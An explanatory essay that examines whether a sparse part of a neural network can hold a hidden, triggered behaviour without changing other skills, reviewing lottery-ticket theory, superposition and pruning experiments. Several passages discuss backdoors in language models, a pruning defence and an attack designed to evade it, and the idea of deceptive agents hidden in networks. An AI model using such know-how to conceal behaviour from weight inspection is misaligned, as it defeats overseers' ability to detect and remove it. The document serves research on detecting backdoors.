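# Can a sparse part of a neural network learn a hidden behaviour and leave other skills unchanged?

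## The claim and the four things it can mean

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers can often delete most of these numbers from a trained network with little loss of performance. Some people infer from this that a few parameters could hold an extra behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, without changing the model's other skills. Whether this inference is sound matters to anyone who hopes to find or remove such a behaviour by examining the weights.

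### Parameters, training and hidden behaviours

A network works in layers. In the notation of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, layer *i* computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the layer before, wᵢ is a table of weights, bᵢ is a list of offsets (also parameters) and φ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of aᵢ is the output of one neuron. A common choice of φ turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron can be active on one input and dormant on another.

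Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's errors on a batch of examples, and the training program calculates how a slight change to each parameter would change the loss. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This process is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are random samples. Fine-tuning resumes this process on a pretrained model, with a smaller dataset, to teach it something specific. A network is overparameterised if it has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data or do its task.

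Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes each token's list separately. Heads and neurons each consist of many weights. If each token's list has 4,096 entries, one ordinary neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and 4,096 outgoing ones, so a study that traces a behaviour to ten neurons has traced it to about 80,000 weights.

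A hidden behaviour appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger, and does not show in ordinary use or testing. Security researchers call it a backdoor if someone planted it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor in the Gaperon language models, which switch from English to French or German when given a three-word Latin phrase.

### Three kinds of sparsity in six weights

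A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per parameter, and the parameters marked 1 form a subnetwork. In pruning research, the subnetwork is the entry-by-entry product θ ⊙ m, where θ is the weights and m is the mask. This product keeps the marked weights and sets the rest to zero. In fine-tuning research, however, the unmarked weights usually keep their old values and still affect the network's output.

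In a single layer with three inputs, two outputs and six weights, but no offsets or nonlinear function, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 | Outputs on (1, 1, 1) | Outputs on (1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1, −2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Pruned network | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 4, 3 | 4, −3 |
| Sparse update | 5, 1, −2 | 1, 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 2, 1 |
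| Low-rank update | 5, 3, −1 | 3, 7, 4 | 7, 14 | 1, 0 |

In the pruned network, the output depends on only two weights, so any task the network performs depends on those two alone. The sparse update changes the same two weights, from 4 to 5 and from 3 to 2, but all six weights still contribute to the output. On the input (1, 1, 1), the updated layer gives 4 and 5, while keeping only the two changed weights would give 5 and 2. So even if a fine-tuned model differs from its parent in only 1% of its weights, the behaviour may still depend on the other 99%.

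The low-rank update adds (1, 2, 1) to the first row and twice that to the second. Every weight changes, but two short lists describe the whole change. The list (1, 2, 1) gives the pattern across a row, and (1, 2) gives the size of the change in each row. With six weights, this saves only one number. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two lists of 4,096 numbers can specify a change to all 16.8 million entries. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the model and trains updates of this kind.

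The last column of the table matters for isolation because it shows that the number of weights changed does not determine which of the layer's outputs change. On the input (1, −1, 1), the sparse update changes both outputs, but the low-rank update, which changed every weight, changes neither because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

### The argument in four steps

The argument usually appears in pieces. The version below is a reconstruction from the lottery-ticket literature. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) began this line of research by finding small subnetworks that train alone about as well as the full network.

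1. Large networks have more parameters than they need.
2. A sparse subnetwork can learn a task on its own.
3. So an extra behaviour could occupy parameters that the model's other skills do not use.
4. So training would put it there.

The evidence for the starting points is good. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) write that decades of pruning experiments support the view that networks have surplus parameters, and that many replications support the existence of subnetworks that can be trained alone. They are otherwise critical of the lottery picture.

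The clearest statement of the link between spare capacity and an extra behaviour comes from computer security. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that misbehaves on triggered inputs but still performs well on clean ones must have had "spare learning capacity". *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves theorems based on a similar idea. It defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can memorise on top of the correct answers. A successful backdoor attack, as the paper defines it, exists exactly when this capacity is above zero for the inputs an attacker could produce. The theorems cover which functions a family of classifiers can express, but not where in a network the memorised part would sit.

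The sources for the last step are mostly forum posts. In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a subnetwork is "already decent at the task" at the random start, and training reinforces it and dampens the others. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, johnswentworth quotes this summary with approval as a simple picture. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski concludes that some versions of the hypothesis seem to imply that random networks contain deceptive agents before any training, a claim he labels contentious.

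Forum commenters have applied the same idea to subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a "student" model comes to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that prefers owls. The commenters guess that fine-tuning the teacher strengthens a sparse subnetwork, and that a student with the same starting weights has this subnetwork in the same place. This is close to the whole argument, but it came with a list of experiments still to run, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the phenomenon is fragile and depends on LoRA and on particular tokens in the context.

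### Why the conclusion does not follow

A network's surplus parameters may still be in use. Suppose a network computes 6x with a single weight of 6, and an engineer replaces it with two weights of 3 whose outputs are added. One weight is now surplus, since the engineer could delete either and double the other. But the network uses both, so overwriting just one to store something else would make the answer wrong. A whole network could be redundant in this way and have no parameters free to store anything new. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) points to a related difficulty in real networks: one overparameterised network can contain several different subnetworks that train well alone, so parameters that look spare when considering one subnetwork may belong to another.

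A subnetwork that trains successfully alone can also fail inside a larger network. Martinelli and colleagues tested this by training small networks (students) to imitate a network of the same size (the teacher), which had four hidden neurons. They kept the random starting points from which a student succeeded, so each was a winning ticket by construction. Then they added one neuron with random weights and trained the larger network. Only about 65% of runs succeeded, so containing a winning ticket was not enough. They attribute the failures to the surrounding weights, which also have to settle into a state where they do not interfere. A five-neuron network is far smaller than a language model, but the same team also damaged winning tickets in an image classifier by restoring some deleted connections, with starting values that opposed the ticket's first training step.

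The step from "could" to "would" is the weakest. Gradient descent moves each parameter according to the slope of the loss, and nothing in the basic rule favours parameters that other skills don't use. Frankle and Carbin suggested that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", but they called this an untested conjecture and kept it separate from their hypothesis. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum review of the early papers, accepts that Kokotajlo's summary goes beyond the original experiments. It adds that "decent" may mean better than chance but worse than a simple linear model, and that the early subnetwork still has a lot to learn. This also weakens Demski's worry, since finding a subnetwork in random weights that *could become* deceptive under training is much less alarming than finding one that already is.

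*It's not a lottery, it's a race* (2026) gives the conjecture some support. It reports that the angle between a neuron's starting weights and its target direction largely predicts which neurons grow most. The random start therefore helps decide which neurons the network comes to rely on. This doesn't establish whether a second behaviour, learned later, will use neurons that the first left free.

Liu and colleagues found that small classifiers can store a backdoor in separate neurons, but that an attacker can avoid this. In their backdoored face and speech recognisers, some neurons were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones, as the argument predicts. They then deleted neurons from the last convolutional layer of each network, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The trigger's success rate fell from 99%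 to 0% in the face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in the speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. The remaining success in the last two suggests that part of the backdoor ran through neurons that clean inputs also need, or through other layers. When they designed an attack to evade this defence, the same neurons carried both the clean and the triggered behaviour.

A hidden behaviour may not need much storage of its own. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that the Gaperon trigger redirects the model's existing ability to produce ordinary French or German. Training had to add a way to recognise three Latin words and a link to the parts of the network that produce those languages, which other skills also use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cautions that other types of trigger, including ones that fine-tuning introduces, may work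 quite differently.

### Existence, trainability, localisation, isolation

"A sparse part of the network can learn a hidden behaviour" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own experiment.

*Existence* means that some sparse subnetwork, with some set of weight values, can produce the behaviour. One example or a proof is enough to establish it, and the researcher may find the example by any method, even one unlike any real training run. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes an extreme case, the "strong" lottery ticket, which is a subnetwork of random weights that performs well without any weight training and so provides no evidence about what training does.

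*Trainability* is the claim that training only a sparse subnetwork is enough to teach the behaviour. To test it, a researcher chooses a mask, freezes the parameters outside it or sets them to zero, trains the rest and checks whether the behaviour appears. Random masks of the same size make a good control, because if they do equally well, only the number of trained parameters mattered. The source of the mask also matters. Frankle and Carbin trained the full network first and kept its largest weights, so their masks already contained information from a complete training run. Finding such subnetworks in advance remains impractical, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025).

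*Localisation* is the claim that the behaviour ends up in a sparse subnetwork even when ordinary training is free to change every parameter. To test this, the researcher fine-tunes the model without restrictions, picks out a small set of parameters and makes two swaps. Copying their new values into the original model shows whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and restoring their old values in the fine-tuned model shows whether they are necessary. Both swaps are worth doing because their results can differ in a redundant network, and both need a comparison with other sets of the same size. If the researcher also *optimises* the choice of parameters until the behaviour appears, the search may find a subnetwork that can produce the behaviour but that training never relied on, which would support only the existence claim.

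A successful test of trainability or localisation also proves existence, since it produces an example, though in most fine-tuning studies the example works only with the other weights in place. None of the three implies *isolation*, the claim that the behaviour can be added or removed with other skills unchanged. Many people take isolation for granted. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the default expectation of fine-tuning as a model that acquires "the intended behavior and little else". To test isolation, a researcher has to measure a wide range of other skills before and after, preferably against a twin model that had the same fine-tuning without the hidden behaviour, so that the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning are not attributed to the behaviour. Two models can both answer 90% of a test correctly and get different questions wrong,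 so it is better to compare them answer by answer than by average score. Even then the result is only an upper bound. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no changed answers, the true rate of change on prompts of that kind could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.3%.

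## Mathematical proofs that subnetworks exist

The best evidence that such subnetworks exist comes from untrained networks. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any given target network, and it can be obtained just by deleting the other weights. The winning tickets in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* still need training. Researchers observed the stronger effect in experiments and proved it soon afterwards.

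### Untrained subnetworks that classify images

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched image classifiers with random weights for subnetworks that work without training the weights. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but never the weights. It also updates the scores of weights outside the current subnetwork, so a dropped weight can return if including it would lower the loss.

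The largest test used Wide ResNet-50, a classifier with 69 million weights, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A subnetwork of 20.6 million random, untrained weights classified 73.3% of the test images correctly. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, gets the same score, while training all of Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. Within each layer of the subnetwork, the weights all had the same size and a random sign. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution instead lowered the score to 67.95%.

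Although the weights stay random, the mask contains a lot of learned information. There are about 2 to the power of 60 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, so the mask can store about 60 million bits, or over 7 megabytes. The subnetworks are also not very sparse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and worst near 0% and 100%. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept.

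*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a related method that deletes no connections. Each connection has a short list of fixed random values, and the algorithm picks one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network reached 97.0% accuracy with two options per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### The first proof

Ramanujan and colleagues also gave an informal reason to expect good subnetworks. Let q be the small chance that any one subnetwork matches the target, and let S be the number of subnetworks. If subnetworks matched independently, the probability that none matched would be (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a billion, 40 weights would be enough, since they have about 1.1 trillion subsets and roughly 1,100 of those should match. But subnetworks overlap, so their chances are not independent, and q shrinks as the target grows. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a matching subnetwork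 exists, but does not show how large the random network has to be.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof with an explicit bound. The proof compares a target network that has *l* layers and weights of limited size with a much wider random network that has 2*l* layers. With high probability, some subnetwork of the random network gives an output within ε of the target's on every input of length 1 or less.

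The doubled depth gives the proof room to build each target weight out of random ones. The nonlinear function in these networks is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). To imitate a connection that multiplies its input x by w, the proof uses the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx)

and builds the two terms from two paths, each running through one neuron in an added layer. A path has two random weights, one into the neuron and one out of it, and their product has to be close to w. With enough neurons in the added layer, some pair of paths will fit by luck. The mask keeps that pair and deletes the alternatives.

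The resulting subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor. The random network containing it is far larger, with a width polynomial in the target's size and 1/ε. The subnetwork is therefore a small fraction of the random network mainly because the random network is so large.

The result depends on deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that if the mask can only remove entire neurons from a random network with one hidden layer, pruning is equivalent to leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. Such a model cannot efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron. The main theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a behaviour can be found in a handful of whole neurons.

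### The subset-sum step

Malach and colleagues needed so many random weights because they matched each target weight with the single closest candidate. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, instead used a mask that keeps several candidates whose sum approximates the target weight.

Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random candidates are 0.81, −0.46, 0.29, −0.13 and 0.55. The closest single candidate is 0.29, which misses by 0.08. Adding three of the candidates gets closer, since 0.29 + 0.55 − 0.46 = 0.38, which misses by 0.01. Five candidates have 32 subsets, including the empty one, so they can produce up to 32 different sums.

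A sixth candidate would double the number of subsets, because each existing subset could include it or leave it out. In the ideal case, where the sums are evenly spread, each added candidate halves the error, so the number of candidates needed grows with the logarithm of the precision. The table gives the smallest number of candidates that could approximate every target between −1 and 1 to within a given error.

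| Largest error allowed | Candidates needed if the mask keeps one | Candidates needed if the mask may add several |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

Random sums bunch together and leave gaps, so in practice both methods need more candidates than this. The hard part is to prove that the logarithm survives. George Lueker had done so in 1998, in work unrelated to neural networks. He showed that C·log(2/min(ε, δ)) random numbers between −1 and 1 are enough, for some constant C, to bring every target between −0.5 and 0.5 within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Pensia and colleagues adapted his theorem to ReLU networks. For a target of width *d* and depth *l*, a random network of depth 2*l* needs a width proportional to

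d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

*Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) independently proves a logarithmic bound by approximating each target weight as a sum of binary fractions. For example, 0.37 is roughly 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128, and each further binary digit halves the possible error. The random network draws its weights from a distribution with many values near zero, so it probably contains a piece of about every size. For a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and an allowed error of 0.01, the random network needs at most 630 added neurons per target weight under this bound, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ under the bound of Malach and colleagues.

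The logarithmic factor is close to the best possible. A network with N parameters has at most 2^N masks, and each mask gives one function. If the target has d² weights and each can take about 1/ε distinguishable values, there are about (1/ε)^(d²) targets to cover, so N must be at least about d²·log(1/ε). Pensia and colleagues make this counting argument rigorous for networks with one hidden layer. A random network must therefore be larger than the trained network it replaces, because a mask stores only one bit per parameter.

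They also tried the method on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights. In 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, a solver rebuilt the weights from about 3.7 million random numbers, roughly nine for each weight. The copy kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. The solver started from the target's finished weights, so it copied a known behaviour rather than discovering one from data.

With high probability, a single random network contains a subnetwork for every target of the chosen size. The five candidates above show this on a small scale, since 0.29 − 0.46 also gives exactly −0.17. If the kind of deceptive agent Demski worries about finding in random networks fits in a small network, the theorem in a sense confirms the worry, but the same random network also contains a subnetwork that does the opposite. So when a behaviour appears only after someone optimises a mask, this is evidence only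 that a subnetwork for it exists.

### Extension to attention

These proofs cover networks made of ordinary layers, but a transformer also has attention heads. A head multiplies each token's list of numbers by a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix, then compares the results to set how much one token draws on another. A "value" matrix and an "output" matrix determine what information passes between tokens.

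*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to attention heads. A single random matrix cannot in general be pruned to imitate an arbitrary matrix, so the proof matches the product of the query and key matrices instead of each matrix separately. Attention scores depend only on this product, and a product of two random matrices provides the sums that the subset-sum method needs. The same approach works for the value and output matrices. Since attention already contains these pairs, the random version needs no extra layers.

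It does need to be wide. For H heads and input lists of length d₁, the query and key matrices in each head must have an inner dimension of at least

n_K ≥ C · d₁ · log(8Hα³d₁^(3/2) / ε)

where C is an unspecified constant and α, which is at least √d₁, comes from a bound on the inputs. The value matrix has a similar condition. To see the scale, take 32 heads, lists of 4,096 numbers, α = 64 and ε = 0.01, and set C to 1 for illustration. The formula then gives about 144,000. A trained head in a model of this size typically has an inner dimension of 128. Real language models are overparameterised, but not in this way or to this degree.

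The theorem also assumes that no target matrix makes an input vector longer, and that the random query and key weights come from an unusually wide range, from −n_K^(1/4) to n_K^(1/4). Under these assumptions, the error does not grow with the length of the text.

Otsuka and colleagues prove a similar result for a full transformer without normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers between operations. Nearly all current language models have these layers. Errors also build up from block to block. In the width condition, the powers inside the logarithm grow with the square of the number of blocks. A logarithm turns a power into a multiplier, so doubling the depth could require about four times the width.

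In a small synthetic task, the measured error of a pruned random head fell exponentially, as in the theorem. It was roughly 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the inner dimension, or about 0.04 at n = 50 and 0.002 at n = 100. The team also ran edge-popup on random GPT-2 language models, which do have normalisation layers. Enlarging the query and key weights by the theory's factor of about 2.8 improved the best subnetworks and brought them closer to trained models. This suggests that the result extends beyond the conditions of the proof, though how far is unknown.

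### Many computations in the same neurons

A mask for one target deletes weights needed for another, so a random network does not perform all its hidden computations at once. A language model with a hidden behaviour has to keep its ordinary skills working at the same time, and a separate body of theory covers this case.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French". The network represents feature *i* as a direction vᵢ, a list of numbers of length 1 with one entry per neuron. If xᵢ is the strength of each feature, the neurons together hold the sum of all the xᵢvᵢ. To read feature *j*, the next layer multiplies this sum by vⱼ entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives

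xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct answer. The second is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with vⱼ.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Any two directions then have a dot product of −0.5. When only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both correct signals lose half their strength. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together. In this literature, "sparse" usually means that features are rarely active, not that there are few weights.

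When a layer of m neurons stores features as random directions, the interference from k other active features is typically about √(k/m). With 4,096 neurons, 40 active features cause an error of about 0.1, and 1,000 cause an error of about 0.5. This mainly limits how many features can be active at once, but the layer can still store far more than m features.

Storing features is easier than computing with them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a small network that calculates absolute values to show that networks can also compute in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) extends this with a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of features in a single layer, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

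A simplified scheme shows how this is possible. It has 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1, which form 499,500 pairs. Each of its 5,000 neurons is connected to a random tenth of the features and outputs the number of its active features minus 1, or 0 if none are active. About 50 neurons connect to both feature A and feature B, and the average of their outputs is the reading for "A and B". If only A and B are active, all 50 output 1, so the reading is 1. If only A is active, the reading is 0. If A and C are active, the reading should still be 0, but about 5 of the 50 neurons also connect to C and output 1, so the reading is about 0.1. This error is another case of interference, and it grows with the number of active features. If A and five other features are active but B is not, the reading averages 0.5, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would start to produce false positives.

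Suppose that "A and B" is a trigger and an engineer deletes the 50 neurons that detect it. These neurons are only 1% of the layer, so the trigger is well localised in one sense, but each of them helps detect nearly 5,000 pairs. Every other pair that includes A or B loses about a tenth of its neurons, and every pair that includes neither loses about 1%. The engineer could do less damage by changing only how the next layer reads "A and B". There is less scope for this if the next layer also stores its results in superposition, as it does in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

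### Why efficient packing shares weights

The same trade-off appears when fitting many small networks into a large one. Suppose each small network is 32 neurons wide and the large one is 4,096 wide. If each small network gets its own neurons, the large one can hold 128 small networks. Each layer of the large network has 16.8 million weights, but the small networks use only 131,072 of them, or 0.8%. The rest would connect different small networks, so they must be zero to keep the networks separate.

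Each small network needs 32 × 32 weights per layer, so the large network has enough weights for at most 16,384 of them. Like the counting argument above, this gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that the small networks have nothing in common and need weights of the same precision. Interference may keep a real design well below this limit. But any design that holds many more than 128 small networks must use the connecting weights, so neurons and weights serve several small networks at once and the networks are no longer stored separately.

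This weakens the argument that spare capacity leads to separate parameters. A model with spare capacity could store a hidden behaviour in separate neurons, but this isn't necessary. If the trigger's features are inactive on ordinary text, they add nothing to the interference term there. The behaviour could then share nearly all its neurons with other skills and still leave their outputs almost unchanged until the trigger appears. Good results on ordinary tests may therefore support isolation, but they are poor evidence that the behaviour has its own parameters.

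A model may also fail to learn rare features. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which had 1,000 features, more frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features ended up either almost fully represented or almost absent. A model might therefore not learn a trigger that appears only a few times in a huge training set. This would not protect it from someone who fine-tunes it on data where the trigger is common.

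The theorems on random networks prove that subnetworks exist under their stated conditions, and the superposition constructions show that one set of weights can carry many computations, but neither shows where gradient descent will put a behaviour. In the proofs, someone who already knows the target picks the mask. Orseau and colleagues call this an "oracle" pruning procedure, and Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for every dataset. Gradient descent starts without the target's weights and adjusts all the parameters together. Orseau and colleagues conjecture that one of its main effects may be to prune connections by driving their weights towards zero.

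## Pruning and retraining experiments

In the winning-ticket experiments, researchers have a dataset but no finished network to copy, so they have to find the mask by training.

### The original procedure

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* sets out the procedure that later studies adapt:

1. Give a network random weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that ended closest to zero. The survivors define a mask m.
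4. Reset each survivor to its saved value, which gives the subnetwork θ₀ ⊙ m.
5. Train this subnetwork, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

Frankle and Carbin found that deleting all the unwanted weights at once works, but they got smaller tickets by repeatedly training the network, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights, and resetting the rest to their initial values. Seven rounds leave 21% of the weights and fifteen leave 3.5%, so finding a very small ticket takes about fifteen training runs.

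The hypothesis is that some mask leaves a subnetwork that, when trained from its original initial weights, at least matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps and with far fewer weights. The first test used Lenet, a three-layer network with 266,000 weights, on the MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and with 3.6% left, it was about the same.

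As a control, "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" kept each mask but drew new random starting values for the remaining weights. These subnetworks fell below the full network's accuracy once only 21% of the weights remained, while the tickets, which kept their original starting values, fell below it only at 2.9%. So in this network, the tickets' accuracy depends on their original starting values as well as the mask.

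Three convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The best tickets beat the full networks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and all three networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained. In two of the three, moderately pruned subnetworks also kept or improved their accuracy when given new random starting values, so some of the benefit came from the choice of which weights to keep.

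These experiments test what a subnetwork can do after the other weights have been removed. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that when all the weights are trained together, SGD seeks out a well-initialised subset. They offered this to explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, because a large network has more possible subsets and so is more likely to contain a well-initialised one. Step 5 cannot test the conjecture, because the competing weights have been removed by then.

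Weights in the winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, which rules out the idea that tickets win because they start close to their final values. But it doesn't show that training targets these weights, because the mask keeps weights that ended far from zero. Most weights start near zero, so the ones it keeps would tend to have moved further anyway.

### The challenge from larger networks

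Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind *Fine-Pruning*, soon questioned the importance of the starting values. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, they repeated the comparison on larger image classifiers and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives some of the accuracies they measured on CIFAR-10 after deleting weights in one go.

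| Network | Weights deleted | Initial learning rate | Full network | Original starting values | New random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.18 | 93.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |

At the lower learning rate, the original values improved accuracy by about one percentage point. At the higher rate, which is standard for these networks and gave better accuracy throughout, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the team deleted whole channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) instead of single weights, the original values did not help at either rate.

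The two teams' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Frankle and Carbin also found no winning tickets in VGG-19, a network with 20 million weights, at a learning rate of 0.1. When they added a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. They replied that a heavily overparameterised network can lose up to about 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values, and that the original starting values matter only when more weights are removed.

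That threshold varies. Liu and colleagues deleted 95% of the convolutional weights in VGG-19, gave the remaining weights new random values, and trained the subnetwork for longer so that the total computation equalled the full network's. The subnetwork scored 93.63%, compared with 93.50% for the full network. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights deleted reached 74.9% when trained from new random values and 76.1% when it kept its trained weights.

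Other comparisons have not settled how much the values of the retained weights matter. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) collects conflicting results on whether to fine-tune a pruned network or train it from scratch, and its own tests mostly favour fine-tuning. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* notes that the field has no agreed experimental setting, which partly explains the conflict.

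### Rewinding to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, confirmed that the original procedure fails in larger networks under standard settings. When ResNet-20 was pruned to 16.8% of its weights, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and no better than versions with a random mask or new starting values. The procedure also failed in VGG-16 and two ImageNet classifiers.

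The team then changed step 4 to "rewind" the surviving weights to their values from early in training, instead of resetting them to their random starting values. This worked in all four networks. For ResNet-20, rewinding to about step 500 of 63,000 was enough, and for VGG-16, to about step 1,000. The ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, needed rewinding to 5.5% and 3.5% of the way through training.

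They link this early point to the stability of training. SGD takes its examples in random order, so two runs from identical weights end in different places. To measure the difference, the team copied a network at step k, trained both copies to the end with different random orders, and blended the resulting weights W₁ and W₂:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1

The instability at step k is the highest value of E(α), the error of the blended network, minus the average error of the two copies. When two copies of the full ResNet-20 separate at step 0, each has an error of about 8%, but somewhere between them the blended network's error reaches about 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The instability is then about 80 percentage points. The team counted anything under 2 points as stable, meaning that the two runs had in effect found the same solution.

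At the highest sparsities tested, the subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable. The small Lenet was stable from the start, as were the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 variants with warm-up or a low learning rate. The original procedure works in these cases. In the other networks, the subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at nearly the same step. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) reports a similar pattern for tickets moved between networks of different depth. Tickets moved to ResNet-32 from the shallower ResNet-20 lost 9 points in the worst case when blended, while those from the even shallower ResNet-14 lost 70 points and were less accurate. Neither study shows that stability *causes* the accuracy, since whatever makes training smoother could produce both.

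Frankle and colleagues also mapped how much pruning each network could take, if they were free to choose the rewinding point.

| Share of weights left | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Even a random mask matches the full network | above 80% | above 16.8% |
| Only masks from the procedure match it | 13.4% to 80% | 1.2% to 16.8% |
| Neither matches it | below 13.4% | below 1.2% |

The two networks differ greatly in how much can be pruned from them, and VGG-16 has over fifty times as many weights as ResNet-20. A result such as "98% of the weights can be removed" therefore describes one network on one task.

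Rewinding weakens the claim that the random initial weights determine which subnetworks succeed. In the larger networks, the successful subnetworks start from weights that have already been through some training of the full network. This matters less for the argument about hidden behaviours, because a developer or attacker usually adds one to a pretrained model, long after this early training.

### Tickets in a pretrained language model

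Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran the experiments closest to that situation in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*. BERT is a transformer with 110 million parameters, pretrained to predict hidden words in English text. For each of ten language tasks, they fine-tuned the model, deleted the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their pretrained values and repeated these steps. They called a subnetwork a winning ticket if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's.

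| Task | Weights deleted | Full BERT | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
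| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

Both the mask and the pretrained values matter here. Shuffling the pretrained values within each layer usually worked better than drawing new ones, but it still performed much worse than the tickets. Rewinding to a later point in fine-tuning did not notably improve results, presumably because pretraining had already provided the benefit that rewinding would give.

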